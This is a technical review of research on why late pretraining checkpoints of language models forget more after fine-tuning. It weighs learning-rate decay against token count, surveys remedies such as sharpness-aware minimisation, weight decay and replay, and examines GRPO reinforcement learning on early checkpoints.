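The team also fine-tuned checkpoints from these runs for 500 steps at fixed learning rates. At high fine-tuning rates, SmolLM3's forgetting also jumped at the cooldown, as did the angle between its base and fine-tuned activations, which had been constant until then. By that point, SmolLM3 had been trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. OLMo-1B's fine-tuned scores peaked at about 2,350 tokens per parameter, so if fragility depended on that ratio, SmolLM3 should have become more fragile well before its cooldown.

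The jump in SmolLM3 is good evidence of greater fragility, but it does not establish catastrophic overtraining, because a cooldown normally improves the base model and may offset the extra forgetting. The fine-tuning learning rate was also fixed, so the result does not show how much forgetting a developer could avoid by choosing a smaller rate after the cooldown.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that decay is the cause is correlational, and that most of their models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Developers also often change the data when the cooldown starts, as the OLMo 2 team did, so the new data could have caused a jump seen at that point in a public run.

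The team tested learning-rate decay directly but did not find the claimed effect. Starting from a late SmolLM3 checkpoint, they continued pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness followed much the same course in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. The team suspects that the run was too short or that switching to a different dataset disturbed it. The first explanation is quite plausible, since the decay covered only about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in SmolLM3's original cooldown. Even so, this was the study's only experiment that changed the decay alone, and its result went against the main claim.

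### The same jump in quantisation error

Better-controlled evidence comes from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. Like random noise, it changes the weights without teaching the model anything, so the resulting rise in loss is another measure of fragility. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantised hundreds of checkpoints from public runs to 3 and 4 bits and measured the relative rise in loss. The models had up to 32 billion parameters, and the runs used up to 15 trillion tokens.

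In SmolLM3, the error rose early in training, stayed roughly level through the long stage of constant learning rate, and rose sharply during the cooldown. In OLMo 2, the error grew gradually during the slow cosine decay, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell quickly to zero in mid-training.

The team then pretrained a 160-million-parameter model on a single source of text. They held the learning rate constant up to 100 billion tokens and started separate cooldowns at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion. Quantisation error rose slightly during the constant stage and sharply in every cooldown. After cooldown, all the models had similar errors, although the longest run used about eight times as much text as the shortest. This experiment avoids the change of data that complicates the public runs, and it shows little effect of token count.

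Earlier studies had concluded that quantisation does more damage to models trained on more text. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced that pattern with a cosine schedule. With a WSD schedule, the error did not grow with the token budget in a 160-million-parameter model, and it grew more slowly than with cosine in a 70-million-parameter one. They conclude that the schedule was the main influence on the earlier results. Token count may still have some effect, since the error still grew in the smaller model, perhaps because a smaller model sees more text per parameter at the same budget.

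The curvature measurements fit the formula fairly well. Early in the constant stage, only the largest eigenvalue rose, while the trace stayed stable. During the cooldown, the 25 largest eigenvalues all rose and the trace climbed steeply, closely following the quantisation error. One would expect this if quantisation acts like noise in many directions.

Models pretrained at lower peak learning rates lost more from quantisation, even though it moved their weights less, because the loss around them was steeper. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a constant-rate run gave a flatter solution than learning-rate decay did. The averaged model was worse than the models trained with decay before quantisation, but better than all of them at 3 bits.

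Unlike quantisation, fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that suit a task, and those directions may be unusually steep or flat. In SmolLM3, quantisation error fell during SFT and the preference optimisation that followed. The quantisation results therefore support the link between decay and sharpness more strongly than the link between sharpness and forgetting.

### Finished runs of different lengths

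Like the study by Springer and colleagues, *EvoLM* trained each model to the end of its own schedule, but on a larger scale. It covered more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and pretraining budgets of up to 320 billion tokens.

Base scores levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model's average score rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, then by less than one percentage point more by 160 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained on at most 80 tokens per parameter, so the evidence that its scores levelled off is weaker.

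To test the effect on post-training, the team first trained each 1-billion model on another 50 billion tokens, mostly maths. It then applied SFT on 100,000 maths problems, followed by reinforcement learning. Maths scores also gained little after 80 billion pretraining tokens, although they still rose. Scores on general reasoning, which covered code, logic, tables and common sense, were mixed:

| General reasoning score, 1-billion model | 80B tokens | 160B tokens | 320B tokens |
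|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT, single answer | 25.4 | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| After SFT, majority of 16 answers | 24.6 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| After SFT, any of 16 answers correct | 55.7 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, single answer | 27.5 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, majority of 16 answers | 31.0 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, any of 16 answers correct | 65.3 | 64.9 | 62.6 |

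The scores based on 16 answers fell by 0.8 to 2.3 points after 160 billion tokens, while the single-answer scores held steady or rose. *EvoLM* presents this as agreeing with Springer and colleagues. The drop suggests that longer pretraining can do some harm even when every learning-rate schedule is complete, but the evidence is weak because the drop is small and the table has only one pretrained model per token budget.

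The extra maths training also makes the result harder to interpret. It had its own full learning-rate schedule, so every model's learning rate was low just before SFT, regardless of its pretraining budget. This stage used 50 billion tokens, which is more than the 20-billion-token model saw in pretraining. Any harm from longer pretraining would be visible after SFT only if it persisted through this stage.

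### Checkpoints against finished runs

*EvoLM*'s detailed scores show how far checkpoints of its 160-billion-token run lagged behind finished runs trained on the same number of tokens. All four models in the table received the same single pass of SFT on 100,000 examples. MATH is a set of competition problems, and Levels 1 and 2 are its easiest.

| Model | Base score | MATH Level 1, single answer | Level 1, any of 16 | MATH Level 2, single answer | Level 2, any of 16 |
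|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, finished run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20B, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40B, finished run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40B, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints' base scores are only about 0.3 points lower, but after SFT the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is 2.5 to 8.6 points lower. The single-answer scores mean little because these models solved only 6 to 13 of the 437 Level 1 test problems.

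A comparison of checkpoints can therefore exaggerate the benefit of more pretraining. In the Level 1 results for 16 answers, doubling the training text from 20 to 40 billion tokens barely improved the finished model. But the unfinished checkpoint at 20 billion tokens scored 11.44, and the finished model at 40 billion scored 17.96. A researcher who compared those two would see a gain of 6.5 points and might credit it to the extra text.

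The fully decayed models in *EvoLM* did better after SFT, while Rofin and colleagues found that decay makes models more fragile. These results are compatible if a cooldown improves the skill that SFT teaches but worsens the loss of general ability, which could easily happen. *EvoLM* tested the former, using maths, and Rofin and colleagues measured the latter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) does conflict with *EvoLM*. It found that models trained without decay were in flatter regions of the loss landscape and did better after SFT.

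### Whether both causes are at work

In large runs, the evidence is stronger for learning-rate decay than for token count. On SmolLM3, two different measures of fragility stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the rate decayed. The 30-billion-parameter model in *No Second Run* is also consistent with this explanation, because its results after SFT were still improving at 11.5 trillion tokens of pretraining at a constant rate.

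But decay to a low final learning rate cannot be the whole cause. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all of their small models, yet those trained longer were more sensitive. Watts and colleagues also found that curvature in the direction of fine-tuning grew with the token budget, in models that each had their own cosine schedule.

The time a model spends at low learning rates might reconcile these results, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested directly. A longer cosine schedule has the same shape as a shorter one but more steps in every part. In the runs of Springer and colleagues, the rate was below a tenth of its peak for about the last 18% of training. That was 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest, so two models with the same final rate had very different amounts of time to become sharper.

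Time would matter if sharpness climbs slowly after its ceiling, 2/η, rises. When the learning rate η decays to zero, the ceiling grows without limit, so it no longer determines the final sharpness, which depends instead on how quickly sharpness climbs and for how long. A slow climb would also explain why the short SmolLM3 test showed nothing.

Watts and colleagues provide some support for learning-rate decay as the cause. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and always lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, but varied how long the decay took. Shorter decays led to less forgetting for the same amount of learning on a code dataset. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of the run, led to the least forgetting, while 20% gave the best base model. Token count and final learning rate were the same throughout, so the differences came from the time spent at reduced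 rates.

The difference between schedules in the quantisation study also fits learning-rate decay as the cause, since a cosine schedule lowers the rate over most of the run and a WSD schedule lowers it only at the end. However, extra text may also have its own effect, for instance through the crowding of facts that Li and colleagues proposed. Longer cosine runs cannot separate the two effects because they have both more text and more steps at low rates.

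Separating the effects of token count and learning-rate decay would take a grid of runs. A researcher could hold the learning rate constant, branch off at several token budgets, and give each branch cooldowns of several lengths, fixed in steps rather than as a share of the run. Every resulting model would then get the same SFT. If forgetting grew only with cooldown length, that would suggest decay was the cause. If it grew with the token budget while cooldown length stayed fixed, that would suggest token count was. The 160-million-parameter experiment comes closest to this design, but it measured quantisation error rather than forgetting and stopped at about 625 tokens per parameter, far below the ratio at which OLMo-1B declined.

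Until someone runs that experiment, the most likely explanation is that learning-rate decay causes most of the added fragility in large runs. Token count probably contributes less, mainly in small models trained for very long. If so, the decline in OLMo-1B is poor evidence that 3 trillion tokens were too many. A run that held the learning rate constant up to 3 trillion tokens and then cooled down briefly might have produced a less fragile model from the same text.

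## Changes to training that reduce the damage

If late checkpoints lose more ability because they are in sharp regions of the loss, a pretraining run that ends in a flatter region should produce a model that keeps more of its ability after the same recipe. Several teams have tested this by changing the pretraining. Others have changed only the fine-tuning, which can limit the damage but provides little evidence about its cause.

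### Leaving out the learning-rate decay

Yano and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens and 8-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. At each size, they trained one model with a constant learning rate after a short warm-up. For six others, they lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak or to zero, using a linear schedule, a cosine schedule or a WSD schedule that decays only in the last quarter of the run. They then applied SFT to every model on the Tülu 3 instruction mixture, choosing a fine-tuning rate for each between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³. The final score was the average of results on AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

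The team repeated the comparison with a mid-training stage, scoring those models on seven tests, and with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per parameter. The table gives the undecayed model's lead over the best decayed one at each stage, in points:

| Model and training | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350B tokens | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, 500B tokens | −0.8 | +1.1 |
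| 1B, with 150B tokens of mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with 225B tokens of mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2T tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2T tokens, with 500B of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

None of these leads is convincing alone. Yano and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA have only about 800 questions each. If two models' results are independent, the choice of questions alone gives the difference between their three-test averages a standard error of about 1 point, and the leads of 0.3 and 0.7 are well within that. The consistency of the leads is better evidence, because the undecayed model beat every decayed one in all six comparisons. Even if the decayed models were so alike that they counted as a single rival, six wins out of six would happen by chance only one time in 64.

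The differences on individual benchmarks were also much larger than the differences in the averages. With mid-training, the undecayed 8-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 points higher than the best competing model on GSM8K and 6.5 points higher on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. But it scored 6.6 points lower on MMLU and 5.6 points lower on AlpacaEval. A developer who wanted a chat assistant might reasonably choose the decayed model.

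Comparing two of these models isolates the effect of learning-rate decay quite well. Both were pretrained at a constant learning rate and saw the same mid-training data. During mid-training, one kept the rate constant and the other lowered it to zero. Both then received SFT at a rate of 10⁻⁶. The undecayed model's DROP score fell from 49.7 to 36.4, and the decayed model's fell from 50.6 to 32.6, a drop almost 5 points larger. On GSM8K, the undecayed model's score rose from 52.8 to 54.7 and the decayed model's fell from 53.9 to 34.5, although the test after SFT gave one worked example instead of eight.

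This decay lasted 225 billion tokens, while the one in Rofin and colleagues' test, which found no effect, lasted about 2 billion. The decayed model also did better on AlpacaEval, so it may have both learned and forgotten more from steps of the same size, as one would expect of a sharper model. The comparison included only one run of each kind.

Yano and colleagues measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian, which was two to three times higher in the decayed models. Across the seven schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, sharper models scored lower after SFT (correlation −0.71). With seven points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

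The fine-tuning learning rate may explain why *EvoLM* found the opposite. Yano and colleagues' undecayed 1-billion-parameter model did best at 3 × 10⁻⁴, while all six decayed versions did best at 10⁻⁴. *EvoLM* probably used 10⁻⁵, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) lists that value among the fine-tuning settings it took from *EvoLM*. A rate 30 times too low for an undecayed model would make the model seem worse at learning than it is. The same problem may have affected the Marin project's comparison of schedules, which also gave every model the same SFT.

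Leaving out the decay requires no extra compute. The cost is a worse base model, which matters to anyone who uses it without fine-tuning.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The optimiser that kept Watts and colleagues' small models from growing more fragile is called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). It minimises the loss under the worst small disturbance ε to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

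Here ρ is the largest disturbance considered. Suppose a sharp valley has a minimum loss of 2.0 and a curvature of 400, while a flat one has a minimum loss of 2.1 and a curvature of 4. An ordinary optimiser would favour the sharp valley because its minimum is lower. With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby loss is 2.0 + ½ × 400 × 0.05² = 2.5 in the sharp valley and 2.105 in the flat one, so SAM favours the flat one.

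Finding the worst disturbance exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this higher point.
4. Return to θ and update the weights with the second gradient.

SAM computes a second gradient at each step, which roughly doubles the compute. Watts and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary AdamW in more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They tuned the pretraining learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which if anything favoured AdamW.

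A model can avoid forgetting by learning little, so the team fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates and compared models that had reached the same loss on the new data. For the 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. Perplexity rose by about 65% and 11%, respectively. The benefit was smallest on Tülu 3, perhaps because its text most resembles the pretraining data.

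SAM's base models had the same or a slightly higher pretraining loss. When Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, SAM's still forgot less, which suggests that the benefit does not come only from SAM learning more slowly, as if training had stopped early. Watts and colleagues attribute the improvement to the loss curving less steeply along the path that fine-tuning took. They also checked that SAM had not simply made the weights move less in fine-tuning.

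Two ways of limiting sharpness that take less compute than SAM had similar effects. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining reduced forgetting even when they made the base model worse, and 4-bit quantisation did the least damage at ten times the learning rate that was best for the base model. Shorter cooldowns also reduced forgetting, and quantisation did less harm after a cooldown of 10% of the run than after one of 20%. It is hard to attribute all of these results to a peculiarity of SAM, and chance is also an unlikely explanation because the pattern recurs across model sizes and datasets. This is the best evidence so far that sharpness causes forgetting, although the models had at most 150 million parameters.

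### A test on OLMo 2

Using SAM only during the cooldown kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the compute instead of 100%. Watts and colleagues used this version for their largest test. They took the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and mid-trained it on 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM. SAM's extra gradients required about as much compute as training on another 50 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of the whole run.

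The two base models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on ten benchmarks, a difference that is probably noise. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of maths problems, the SAM model showed 31% less forgetting at matched fine-tuning loss. The reduction was 22% on StackMathQA and 35% on Tülu 3. The paper's results section describes greater robustness on all four datasets, but according to its conclusion, SAM did not help on MusicPile, a music dataset. If the conclusion is right, the benefit on MusicPile, which was among the largest in the tiny models, disappeared at 1 billion parameters.

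These percentages come from one mid-training run with each optimiser, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs. A single benchmark can also dominate an average. With weights stored in 4 bits, the SAM model's average score fell 40% less than the AdamW model's, but most of the difference came from GSM8K, where the SAM model then scored 35.2 and the AdamW model 21.6. Without GSM8K, the SAM model's average fell about 17% less.

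SAM pretraining also helped when fine-tuning used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier abilities. In the 60-million-parameter models, this method balanced learning and forgetting better after SAM pretraining than after AdamW pretraining.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight θ slightly at each training step, by ηλθ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Most developers set λ to 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on reasoning, common-sense and safety data.

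Stronger weight decay during pretraining generally gave better results after fine-tuning, even in some cases where it had made the base model worse. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising the decay strength λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved the model's average on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The best λ for fine-tuned reasoning was 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 at 140. It might fall further in longer runs, so a developer could not safely use 1.0 in a run of several trillion tokens.

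Smaller weights might help only because a fine-tuning step of fixed size changes them by a larger proportion. To test this, the team varied the fine-tuning learning rate for OLMo 2 models trained at 20 tokens per parameter. Stronger weight decay during pretraining still helped, which makes this explanation less likely.

The improvement is mainly in how well models learn the new task. Models that learned it better also tended to have higher general scores after fine-tuning, but some had lost more from their own base scores. Han and colleagues found that stronger decay made sentiment and topic easier to read from a model's activations and reduced overfitting to the pretraining text, but they acknowledge that these explanations are only correlational. They did not link the benefit to sharpness.

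The safety task is the most relevant to alignability. The team mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, then scored the harmfulness of each model's answers to 100 malicious requests. They report that stronger pretraining decay helped here too, though a test with 100 requests can detect only large differences.

Small differences within some groups could be due to chance, because there were only three values of λ at 4 billion parameters and only four at 140 tokens per parameter. The trend is clearer in the smaller models, which had ten or eleven values each in pretraining.

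### Smaller steps in fine-tuning

Most developers start from a base model that someone else has pretrained, and the simplest remedy open to them is a lower fine-tuning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested this on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on medical calculations from patient notes and measured general ability with tests of maths, coding and instruction-following. The table averages the three models:

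| Fine-tuning method | Medical score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT at 10⁻⁶ | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary SFT at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Reweighted SFT at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.2 | 50.2 |

The lower rate reduced the medical task score by 2.4 points but preserved 31 points of general ability. With about 1,050 medical test questions, the 2.4-point difference is about two standard errors, so it could be partly chance. At the lower rate, Qwen2.5-3B lost 5 points on the medical task, while Gemma3-4B did slightly better.

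The last row shows the team's own method, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. These tokens cause the largest updates and, in the team's analysis, much of the forgetting. The method recovered only part of the general ability lost at the higher rate.

Lin and colleagues also derived a bound on forgetting for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

$$\text{forgetting}\le k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

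Here λ is the effective step size, not weight decay, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the bound doesn't guarantee zero forgetting at any step size.

The advice seems to extend to somewhat larger models. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that higher rates caused substantial losses of earlier abilities in Llama-3.1-8B, though they sometimes improved the new skill.

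But a lower learning rate can sometimes do more damage. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 64.2% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. One pass over reasoning data lowered this to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and to 40.5% at 10⁻⁵. A second pass at the lower rate brought one of the target scores to 88.9%, close to the 90.5% from a single pass at the higher rate, but IFEval recovered only to 41.6%. Too little training on the new task therefore cannot fully explain the greater loss at the lower rate. Developers have to measure general ability at several rates to find the best one.

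None of these experiments compared checkpoints from one pretraining run, so they cannot show whether smaller steps would remove the late decline in OLMo-1B.

### Replaying pretraining data

Developers normally use replay, which mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, to limit forgetting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replay can also improve the skill being taught.

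In one experiment, researchers pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, maths or code, shortening pretraining to keep the total number of steps equal. They calculated that, to match the result with replay, which mixes pretraining data into fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times for maths and 1.09 times for code. Replay may help because it stabilises the first steps of fine-tuning and reduces overfitting to a small dataset.

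Kotha and Liang's largest test used Llama 3.1 8B. Replay raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5 percentage points, from 32.9%, and on a Basque common-sense test by up to 2 points. The Basque gain is about one standard error on a 500-question test, though a range of replay proportions gave some benefit. They measured only the target tasks, so these results don't show how much general ability the models kept.

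Replay requires more training steps. If a fraction r of the steps uses old data, fine-tuning takes 1/(1 − r) times as long, so 20% replay adds a quarter to the training time and 50% doubles it. The extra time is usually acceptable because fine-tuning is short. The original pretraining data may be unavailable, as it was for Llama, but Kotha and Liang used similar public text instead.

A developer who controls pretraining can also put some of the fine-tuning data into the pretraining mix. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that this reduced later forgetting, because the model had already learned more about the domain and fine-tuning had to change it less.

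Kotha and Liang found a larger benefit from introducing the target data while the pretraining learning rate was still falling. In their small models, this was as useful as 6.4 times as much maths data for ordinary fine-tuning. They therefore ask developers to release the weights and optimiser state from before the cooldown. Yano and colleagues' results support the same request. Their undecayed 1-billion-parameter model did best when SFT started at 3 × 10⁻⁴, its learning rate throughout pretraining, and then lowered the rate to zero, in effect serving as the model's cooldown.

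## Reinforcement learning from early and late checkpoints

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model correct answers to imitate, so it can teach something to almost any checkpoint. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only grades the model's own answers, so a checkpoint that never gets a problem right earns no reward to learn from. This is one reason developers usually leave RL until after pretraining and SFT. Recent experiments suggest that RL can work much earlier, at least on easy maths and with suitable pretraining text.

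### How GRPO learns from grades

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes G answers to the same question.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

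$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change the model, and a penalty keeps it close to a reference model.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the strength of the update from one question is the standard deviation of its rewards, √(k(G−k))/G for k correct answers out of G. With eight answers, that is 0.33 for one correct answer and 0.5, the maximum, for four.

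When each answer is correct with probability p, a group contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − (1−p)^G − p^G:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 32 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 18.3% | 80% | 99.8% |

Whether a checkpoint is ready for RL depends on the prompt and the task as well as the weights. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on GSM8K. The model solved 0.08% of problems with a plain instruction and 18.3% when the prompt included three worked examples. With the plain instruction, only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run would have provided any training signal.

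Near the threshold, the outcome depends heavily on chance. With only the question as a prompt, 0.23% of the model's answers were correct, or about 0.6 per early batch of 256. Hou trained it for 80 steps with two random seeds, and one run reached 8.9% while the other reached 1.3%.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses a different advantage formula, which assigns +1 to every correct answer and −1 to every wrong one, so an all-wrong group still changes the model. On average, this change raises the chance that a group contains a success. But the size of the change depends on how strongly p responds to the weights, and for a very rare answer that response is roughly proportional to p. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead brings unsolved problems within the model's reach first, so that mixed groups appear.

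### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 architecture on 50 billion tokens, 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount. They then trained its checkpoints to convergence with SFT, RL, or SFT followed by RL. The maths problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which has an average of 23 worked solutions per problem. SFT used one solution per problem, and RL used only the final answers, with 32 attempts per problem.

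At 4 billion tokens, RL raised the share of GSM8K problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, half the compute-optimal amount, RL alone beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL, without showing the model any worked solutions during post-training.

SFT did better when the team used all the available solutions, beating RL on pass@8 and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 8 or 32 answers is correct. Adding RL after this richer SFT gave the best pass@1. Early RL is therefore most attractive when a developer has many problems with known answers but few worked solutions.

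The pretraining text was unusually favourable for early RL. It came from DOLMino, the mix that OLMo 2 uses for mid-training. About 20% of it was high-quality maths, so the model had trained on roughly 0.8 billion tokens of maths by the 4-billion-token checkpoint. The full mix also includes GSM8K's training problems. A model trained on ordinary web text would probably need many more tokens before RL worked, so 4 billion tokens is not a general threshold.

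### The failed seeds

The 18% result comes from a successful run. From checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed to improve the model on some seeds, and the main figures show only the favourable seeds. Bansal and colleagues disclose this but don't report how many runs failed. If half the runs at 4 billion tokens had stayed near 2%, the average would have been about 10%. Leaving out failures raises only the early part of the curve, which makes early and late checkpoints look more alike than they are.

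In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 fell. Its reward on held-out problems reached only 10%, all of it for formatting. The recipe gave 0.1 points for a wrong answer in the right format, which may have caused training to get stuck. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a group with rewards of 0 and 0.1 produces advantages as large as one with rewards of 0 and 1. The model can therefore learn the format first, and once every answer is well formatted but wrong, all rewards are equal and there is no learning signal.

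This explanation is incomplete, because the failed run's reward on its training problems was almost the same as the successful run's. The failed run may have memorised answers, since it went through the problems ten times. A developer who watched only the training reward would not have noticed the failure.

Training with random rewards would help separate better formatting from better maths. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward RL to probe model capability, comparing 25 pretraining and 12 mid-training checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 under fixed conditions. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something else. Running the same control at 4 billion tokens would show how much of the rise from 2% to 18% came from learning which answers were correct.

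Sampling more answers per question didn't improve the final result, even when successes were rare. Using a finished OLMo 2 model, Bansal and colleagues compared 5 and 64 attempts per question on easy and hard problem sets. Both settings reached similar scores, and 5 attempts generally took less compute, especially on the hard set. This may be because sampling in groups of 64 produces fewer mixed groups per answer. At a success rate of 1%, 47% of groups of 64 are mixed and so provide a training signal, compared with 5% of groups of 5, but the larger groups require almost 13 times as many answers.

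### Harder problems need different pretraining data

Early RL was weaker on the competition problems in MATH. It still improved checkpoints from before the compute-optimal point, but it performed worse than SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. The team tried making the base model four times as large with the same 50 billion tokens, and separately tried adding about 10 billion tokens of maths and reasoning text at the original size.

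The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on MATH than the original 1-billion-parameter model both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. The extra maths text made the gain from RL much larger, and RL then matched SFT on one solution per problem. Adding the text also took less compute than using the larger model, because quadrupling the model's size roughly quadruples pretraining compute, while 10 billion extra tokens add about a fifth.

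This is probably because RL needs partial success on the training problems. The extra text roughly doubled the amount of maths in pretraining and included solutions to MATH-style problems. It probably moved many problems from never solved to occasionally solved, the point at which GRPO begins to get a signal. A larger model trained on the original mix may instead have become more reliable on problems that the small one could already sometimes solve. Counting the groups that contained both correct and incorrect answers in each model would have tested this explanation, but Bansal and colleagues did not do so.

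The comparison does not show that data matters more than size in general, because the team chose the extra text to suit the test and gave the larger model no such text. It also compares gains, but a developer choosing a model to release would care more about the final score.

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. This fits the threshold explanation but is fairly weak evidence for it, because both numbers tend to rise during pretraining, as does almost any other measure of progress. A stricter test would compare checkpoints with the same pretraining loss but different pass@k, or check whether pass@k predicts which checkpoints have failed seeds.

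### Side effects on general ability

SFT lowered the average score on six tests unrelated to maths by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether the team used one solution per problem or all of them. RL left the average almost unchanged. For a developer who wants to add maths ability to an intermediate checkpoint, this difference may matter more than a few points on GSM8K.

It is less clear that the training objective explains the difference. RL works with answers the model already tends to write, so it should change unrelated behaviour less, and it included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the learning rate was also 40 times higher for SFT (4 × 10⁻⁵) than for RL (10⁻⁶), and lowering the SFT rate alone preserved much of the general ability in Lin and colleagues' models. Repeating SFT at several learning rates would show how much damage remains at lower rates.

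Combining the SFT and RL objectives avoided much of the damage. At every step, the team computed an update for each objective from the same weights, then applied the average of the two. The models kept their general ability and had the best pass@32 among recipes that used one solution per problem, though their pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone.

### Sharpening or widening

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this by measuring how RL changes pass@1 and pass@k at a large k. If only pass@1 rises, RL has sharpened the model's existing distribution of answers, but if pass@k rises too, the model can now solve more problems in k attempts.

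Bansal and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and ran RL both directly and after SFT. Direct RL raised pass@1 and pass@32. With SFT first, pass@32 rose during SFT and then declined during RL, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that this sharpening comes from the earlier SFT, perhaps because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions.

Pass@32 can rise without the model acquiring a new ability. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, its pass@32 is 15%. Raising the success rate to 10% lifts pass@32 to 97%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Early checkpoints probably have many such problems, so RL can look like widening at k = 32 and like sharpening at k = 1,000.

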